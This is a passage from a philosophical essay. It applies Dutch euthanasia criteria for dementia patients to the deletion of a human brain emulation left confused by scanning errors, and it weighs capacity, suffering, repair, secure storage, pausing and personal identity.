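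Linssen and Koene describe how scanning errors could make an emulation seem to have amnesia. Neuroscientists believe that the connections between neurons store memories, and manual checks of a reconstructed fruit fly larva's brain suggest that the reconstruction missed some connections. Similar errors in a human scan could erase or distort the emulation's memories.

This case is much closer to the Hague case than the fixed-term clause was. The table applies the Dutch conditions to it, with the operator taking the doctor's role.

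| Dutch condition | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incapacity | Met | The emulation cannot grasp what deletion is, provided its confusion lasts |
| Match with the state described | Partly met | The symptoms fit, but the clause does not call the state unbearable |
| No decisive contraindication | Uncertain | "No" does not withdraw the clause, but it may show how the emulation is faring |
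| Unbearable suffering | Unproven | A flawed model may not express what it feels |
| No reasonable alternative | Usually not met | The operator may be able to pause, store or repair the emulation |
| Independent assessors | Possible | Nobody yet has the necessary training |
| Careful performance | Possible | Deletion can be painless, but the operator must find every copy |

### Incapacity and the state described

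An assessor could give an emulation standard psychological tests of memory, language and planning. In one memory test, a person watches a series of letters and responds when a letter matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. An emulation that fails even the easiest version may not be able to remember the start of an explanation by the time it hears the end.

Linssen and Koene want to use such tests, along with measurements of the model's neural activity, to establish an emulation's fidelity, or how closely it matches the original. But fidelity is different from the capacity to decide about deletion. A faithful emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too, and if the original already had dementia when the laboratory scanned her, even a perfect emulation might lack that capacity. An emulation that has lost her love of opera and half her childhood memories may still understand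 deletion very well.

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They also expect uploading itself to change a person's personality, desires and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately after the upload, before its new life has changed it much. That timing is sensible for measuring fidelity but may be the worst for assessing capacity. An emulation that has just found itself without its old body could be as disoriented as a patient waking from an anaesthetic. The assessor should test it again later, and the operator should not act on the clause until then.

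The words "cannot recognise my family" also need interpreting. If the scan damaged only the part of the brain that handles faces, the emulation might not recognise the woman's husband by sight but might still recognise his voice. She probably meant something worse. Under the Dutch rule, the operator could consider what she told her family as well as what she wrote.

Those conversations might also reveal why the woman wanted deletion, since the defect clause gives no reason. A Dutch patient without unbearable physical suffering must have made clear that she would find the state she described unbearable in itself. The woman may have thought that such an existence would be a torment, or she may just have wanted to spare her family an upsetting imitation of her. Only the first reason would meet the Dutch requirement.

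### What the "no" can reveal

Because the emulation does not understand deletion, its "no" does not automatically withdraw the clause, but the operator still has to find out why it says no. He learns little if the emulation also says no to music, visitors and unrelated questions. But if it says no only when someone mentions switching it off, and relaxes when they change the subject, it may understand more than its test results suggest.

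Unlike a Dutch doctor, the operator can also save the emulation's state and run it again with different settings to see whether it still objects. Linssen and Koene note that modellers can easily compare versions of a model in this way. If the "no" disappears in a more precise simulation, it may have been a computing error, comparable to the woman's movements in 2016, which the District Court accepted were reflexes.

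But every run could create another frightened mind, which the operator would then have to look after or delete. And if a more precise version understands the question, it has capacity, so the operator should listen to its answer and can no longer rely on the clause.

### Signs of suffering

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it. BioEdge quotes his proposal to handle this uncertainty by assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly.

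Assuming that an emulation can suffer is good advice for someone deciding whether to give it pain relief. The assumption is much less useful to an operator who wants to delete the emulation, because a Dutch doctor must be satisfied that the particular patient is suffering unbearably, and assuming that an emulation can suffer doesn't establish that it does. If the operator could meet the condition by assuming the worst, every damaged emulation would qualify.

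Sandberg thinks philosophers will learn more once someone builds a human emulation and asks it whether it is conscious and in pain. A severely confused emulation could not answer reliably. Dutch doctors have the same difficulty with patients who have advanced dementia, and rely heavily on behaviour. According to the official guide of December 2015, in Wijsbek and Nys's translation, anxiety, aggression or agitation can contribute to unbearable suffering in such a patient. If the emulation wept for hours and banged on the doors of its virtual house at night, an assessor might well draw the same conclusion.

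The conclusion would be less secure, however. A doctor knows from other people how distress usually shows in a face and voice, but a flawed scan may have broken the connection between what an emulation feels and what it does. It might scream only because of a fault in the part of the model that controls its voice, or sit quietly while terrified. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations could develop mental disorders that do not occur in nature. An assessor would have no earlier patients to compare them with.

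Philosophical arguments that emulations can be conscious do not settle this either. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that work in exactly the same way, so that her behaviour never changes. He finds it implausible that her consciousness could fade while she behaved normally and noticed nothing, so he concludes that it would most likely remain. But this argument depends on every replacement working perfectly. A damaged emulation may have lost some experience along with the missing abilities, while other experience, including pain, may be intact.

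The operator could also examine the emulation's neural activity. Linssen and Koene point out that all of it would be easily accessible, though researchers cannot yet generally interpret such activity. If the laboratory had recorded the original's brain while she was calm, anxious and in pain, an assessor could look for similar patterns in the emulation. But the flawed scan might have changed those patterns too.

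A better test might be to try to relieve the distress. Sandberg suggests giving emulated laboratory animals virtual painkillers, and an operator could do the same for a human emulation, or put it in a quieter and more familiar virtual home. If both its behaviour and its neural activity then became calmer, it had probably been suffering. But that would also show the suffering was treatable, so the operator could not claim it had no prospect of improvement.

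### Who should assess it

The Dutch rule generally calls for two independent doctors for a patient this impaired. An emulation needs at least one assessor, such as a geriatrician, who can examine a confused mind, and another who can find out whether a fault in the model is causing the confusion.

Independence may matter even more here than in a nursing home, because if the operator's own mistake caused the defect, deleting the emulation would also destroy the evidence against him. Linssen and Koene want clear rules on liability for emulations that are defective from the start or are damaged by running for a long time at too low a fidelity.

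A damaged emulation also needs someone to speak for it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who feared that the first conscious machines would have severe deficits, experience them, and have no representative on any ethics committee. The emulation's representative should not be the operator's employee. The family should not automatically take this role either, since they may find the emulation painful to be around.

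### Repair

The operator's first option is to change how the model runs. A computer simulates a brain in small time steps. According to Linssen and Koene, steps that are too long can make the model's neurons fire together artificially, and the problem gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Halving the step length typically doubles the amount of computation. If settings like these are causing the confusion, the operator can correct it by paying for more computation, and should do so before claiming he has no reasonable alternative.

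A fault in the scan is harder to correct. If the laboratory kept its images of the brain tissue, it could trace the connections again with better software. If the images are poor, the missing information may be permanently lost, because there is no brain left to scan again.

If the laboratory builds a new emulation from corrected data, it replaces the confused one without helping it. Correcting the existing model a little at a time is more like medical treatment. Chalmers considers a similar case, gradual enhancement of a mind, and thinks it reasonable to say that the person survives if each stage is sufficiently continuous with the one before. Suddenly correcting half the emulation's memories might not meet that standard.

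The emulation may also refuse the repair. Gizmodo's proposed rights for conscious human-like emulations include a right not to have others manipulate their source code against their will. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it. This emulation has been damaged since it first ran, so it has no healthy earlier state to consult.

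Repairing the emulation against its will is easier to justify than deleting it. The operator can save its present state first and restore it if the repair goes badly. Dutch psychiatry likewise allows clinicians to override a refusal when the treatment is temporary and may restore the patient's judgement. If the repair succeeds, the emulation can decide for itself whether to be deleted.

### Storage and the fear of being run again

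If nobody can repair the emulation yet, the operator can save its state and stop running it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full final state of today's most advanced AI systems where possible, so that people could later revive them and improve their existence. They suggest developers might reasonably spend around 0.1% of a system's running costs on storage. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an emulation of a human.

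A human patient goes on suffering while she waits for a cure, so her doctor need not count a treatment that might arrive in thirty years as a reasonable alternative to euthanasia. A stored emulation experiences nothing while it waits, so even a distant prospect of repair could be a reasonable alternative to deletion.

Sandberg is less certain that storage is acceptable. He told Live Science that flawed scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Researchers may not be allowed to switch such emulations off, and it is unclear whether they could store them while trying to make a better version. His doubt is reasonable, because an emulation that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. Storage is a real alternative only if someone is responsible for looking for a repair and reporting regularly on progress.

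The woman who signed the clause might object that she asked for deletion because she feared being stored. A saved emulation can outlast the company that made it, and a later owner might run it again without repairing it. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could secretly copy, imprison and severely mistreat digital minds.

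A thief could wake a stored emulation, make a thousand copies of it, and make every copy suffer for longer than a human life. This risk is a stronger reason for deletion than the original person's wish not to have a successor, because it concerns harm to the emulation itself. Ordinary euthanasia carries no such risk, because no one can wake or copy a dead patient.

Good security would reduce the danger. The operator could encrypt the saved state, keep it off any network, and divide the key among the emulation's representative, a court and an independent archive, so that none of them could restart the emulation alone. They could also agree to delete the saved state if they were about to lose control of it. But Linssen and Koene doubt that anyone can achieve complete security, because attackers keep improving their methods.

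Whether to accept the remaining risk depends on the chance of repair. If the images are intact and researchers are making progress, a few years of well-protected storage seem better than deletion. If the missing information is permanently lost and the only archive is a failing company's server, the original's fear is a serious reason to delete the emulation. That fear would still not satisfy the Dutch rule, which requires that the patient be suffering now, so a doctor may not end the life of a comfortable patient because someone might torture her later.

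The operator could also keep the emulation running and look after it. He could slow it down to save money, and give it company and a predictable routine. If that relieves its distress, he has a reasonable alternative to deletion that doesn't require stopping it.

### Pausing without warning

Suppose the assessors have found no alternative and the operator intends to go ahead. He pauses the emulation mid-sentence without warning it, then deletes it. The obvious comparison is with the sedative that Arends hid in her patient's coffee.

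Two considerations supported the sedative: the woman could not understand an explanation, and she might have panicked at the drip and the injection.

Like the woman, the emulation may be unable to understand an explanation. Once this is obvious, the operator need not keep explaining deletion, just as a Dutch doctor need not keep explaining euthanasia.

The risk of panic does not apply to deleting an emulation. A doctor has to put a needle into a patient's arm, whereas an operator can delete an emulation without doing anything it would notice. Pausing it first therefore spares it no distress. If it is afraid of the staff, they can stay out of its virtual room. An operator who pauses it mainly to stop it from repeating "no" is using the pause to avoid evidence, and the Court's reasons for allowing sedation do not cover that.

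A paused emulation cannot react at all, whereas the sedated woman in The Hague could still move, which gave Arends a last opportunity to stop and think. The operator and the assessors must therefore finish weighing the emulation's objections before they pause it.

A pause can still be useful if it is part of the review. It stops any suffering immediately and gives the assessors time to study recordings, consult other experts and debate the case. If they have doubts, they can restart the emulation. A doctor who is already inserting a drip has little opportunity for any of this. The operator and assessors should agree beforehand on the reason for the pause, its maximum length, and who can order a restart.

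The emulation might object to the pause itself. It may know that it hates being switched off, perhaps because it was once terrified to notice that the clock had jumped. It would then be like a patient who cannot decide about euthanasia but can refuse a needle. The operator should then have a good reason even for a short pause, such as severe distress in the emulation that he cannot relieve in another way.

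The operator must also find every backup to carry out the deletion carefully. Sandberg describes restoring an emulation from a backup as a partial death, because it loses only its memories since the last save. If the operator misses one copy, somebody could start the same confused mind again. The emulation would have lost a few days of memories, and the original person would not have the protection she wanted.

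### The "someone else" problem

All of this assumes that the woman's clause has authority over the emulation. In dementia cases, the same assumption raises what philosophers call the "someone else" problem. On a theory that Wijsbek and Nys attribute to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if strong enough psychological connections, such as memories, link them. A patient with severe dementia has very few such connections to her earlier self. If the theory is right, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and her doctor would be ending someone else's life on her instructions.

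Wijsbek and Nys accept much of this. They agree that the woman in The Hague was no longer the person she had been, and doubt that she was still a person at all, because they think a person needs a certain amount of memory, rationality and autonomy. But they deny that this made her someone else. Following the American philosopher David DeGrazia, they argue that biology makes us the same individual over time. A human being exists before she becomes a person, and may continue to exist after she stops being one. The woman who signed the directive was the same living human being as the patient in the nursing home, and she had been concerned about that human being's future.

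They add that the alternative, that we are essentially persons, has odd consequences. A woman could cease to exist while her body went on living, and a new human being would appear in her place. Her family, however, believe that she is the same woman and has changed.

An emulation's operator cannot use this answer. The laboratory destroyed the woman's brain, and her body is dead. If she was essentially a living human organism, her life ended with the scan, and no emulation of her could be the same individual, however accurate it was. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* likewise concludes that an imaginary patient who uploads his mind before dying of an untreatable illness does not survive if he is a human organism. The argument for applying the directive to the Dutch patient therefore counts against applying the deletion clause to the emulation.

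Whether the emulation is the same individual as the woman who signed the clause is a more serious problem here than it was for the competent emulation, which could reject the clause either way. The damaged emulation cannot revoke the clause, which may still stand if the emulation is the same individual as the signer. If it is someone else, the operator has no authority from her to delete it.

### What could replace bodily continuity

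Chalmers sets out several other theories of identity. He leans towards a psychological theory, though he is unsure of it, in which a person survives if the right mental connections continue, including memories. Under this theory, a good emulation could be the woman who signed. That doesn't help the operator much, because the defect clause takes effect only when the emulation is severely confused and cannot recognise her family. The more clearly the emulation meets that description, the fewer connections it has to her.

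A defender of the clause might answer that dementia also destroys those connections, but gradually. The patient is closely connected to the woman she was last week, who was closely connected to the woman of the week before, and so on back to the day she signed. Chalmers uses a similar chain to argue that someone could survive uploading. He imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain each month with a working electronic part. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills him, so he seems to be the same man after a hundred months.

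The damaged emulation has no such chain behind it. The woman was capable before the upload, and the emulation was confused from the first time it ran. Chalmers notes that someone who doubts that people could survive instant uploading might insist on the intermediate stages. If they are necessary, the dementia patient can still be the signer, but the emulation cannot. The clause would be easier to defend if the laboratory had uploaded the woman gradually and the fault had developed along the way, because her decline would then have been much more like dementia. Today's methods of slicing and scanning brain tissue do not work that way.

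On another theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, if the relation is close enough. Once the original person is dead, the damaged emulation might qualify because there is no other candidate. But if the laboratory then made a much better emulation from the same images, the better one would become her closest successor, and the damaged one would stop being her although nothing had happened to it. Chalmers observes that many people would find it unacceptable for someone's survival to depend on outside facts like this. Under this theory, an operator could also affect whether the clause applied by choosing when to make a second emulation.

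Some philosophers, including those at the Oxford Uehiro Centre, suggest asking whether what matters to the person persists, such as her memories, preferences and ways of thinking, rather than whether identity does. Chalmers attributes a similar idea to Parfit, who thought that someone could survive in the sense that matters without being identical to either of two successors. The damaged emulation might keep the person's temper and taste in jokes but not her marriage or her plans. This overlap would give her some reason to care about what happens to the emulation, but it is much less clear that it would give her the power to order the emulation's death.

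A court could not assume that experts agree on any of these theories. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% towards a biological one. Many of the others were undecided or thought there was no fact of the matter.

The most promising replacement is to treat the clause as evidence about the emulation's interests. The original knew better than anyone what used to frighten or comfort a mind like hers. If she wrote that she could not bear to be lost among strangers, and the emulation is terrified whenever it meets someone, her words help the assessors understand its terror. The assessors could use her words this way even if she and the emulation are different individuals.

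But this makes her an adviser, without the authority that a patient has over her own life. A woman could not request euthanasia for her twin sister, however well she understood her. Without an account of how the original and the damaged emulation are the same individual, the operator has useful information from the original but no request from the emulation.

### If the damaged emulation is content

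Now suppose the emulation is just as confused but enjoys its days. It does not recognize its husband but is pleased to meet him each morning, waters the same virtual plants over and over, and laughs often. It still says no to being deleted, and still cannot follow an explanation of what deletion is.

A damaged emulation that is content meets the description in the clause as fully as before, but the Dutch rule protects it from deletion because it is not suffering unbearably. The assessors would only have to check that it really is content, since an operator might have made its face and voice look cheerful without relieving its distress.

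Dworkin would have enforced the contented Margo's directive, but he assumed that she was still the woman who had signed it. His argument applies to the emulation only if someone can show that it, too, is still the person who signed the directive. The original may well have hated the thought of her family visiting this cheerful stranger, as den Hartogh would. Her family can respect her feelings by giving the emulation another name or by not visiting. Someone would still have to pay for the emulation's care, and the laboratory should pay if its negligence caused the damage.
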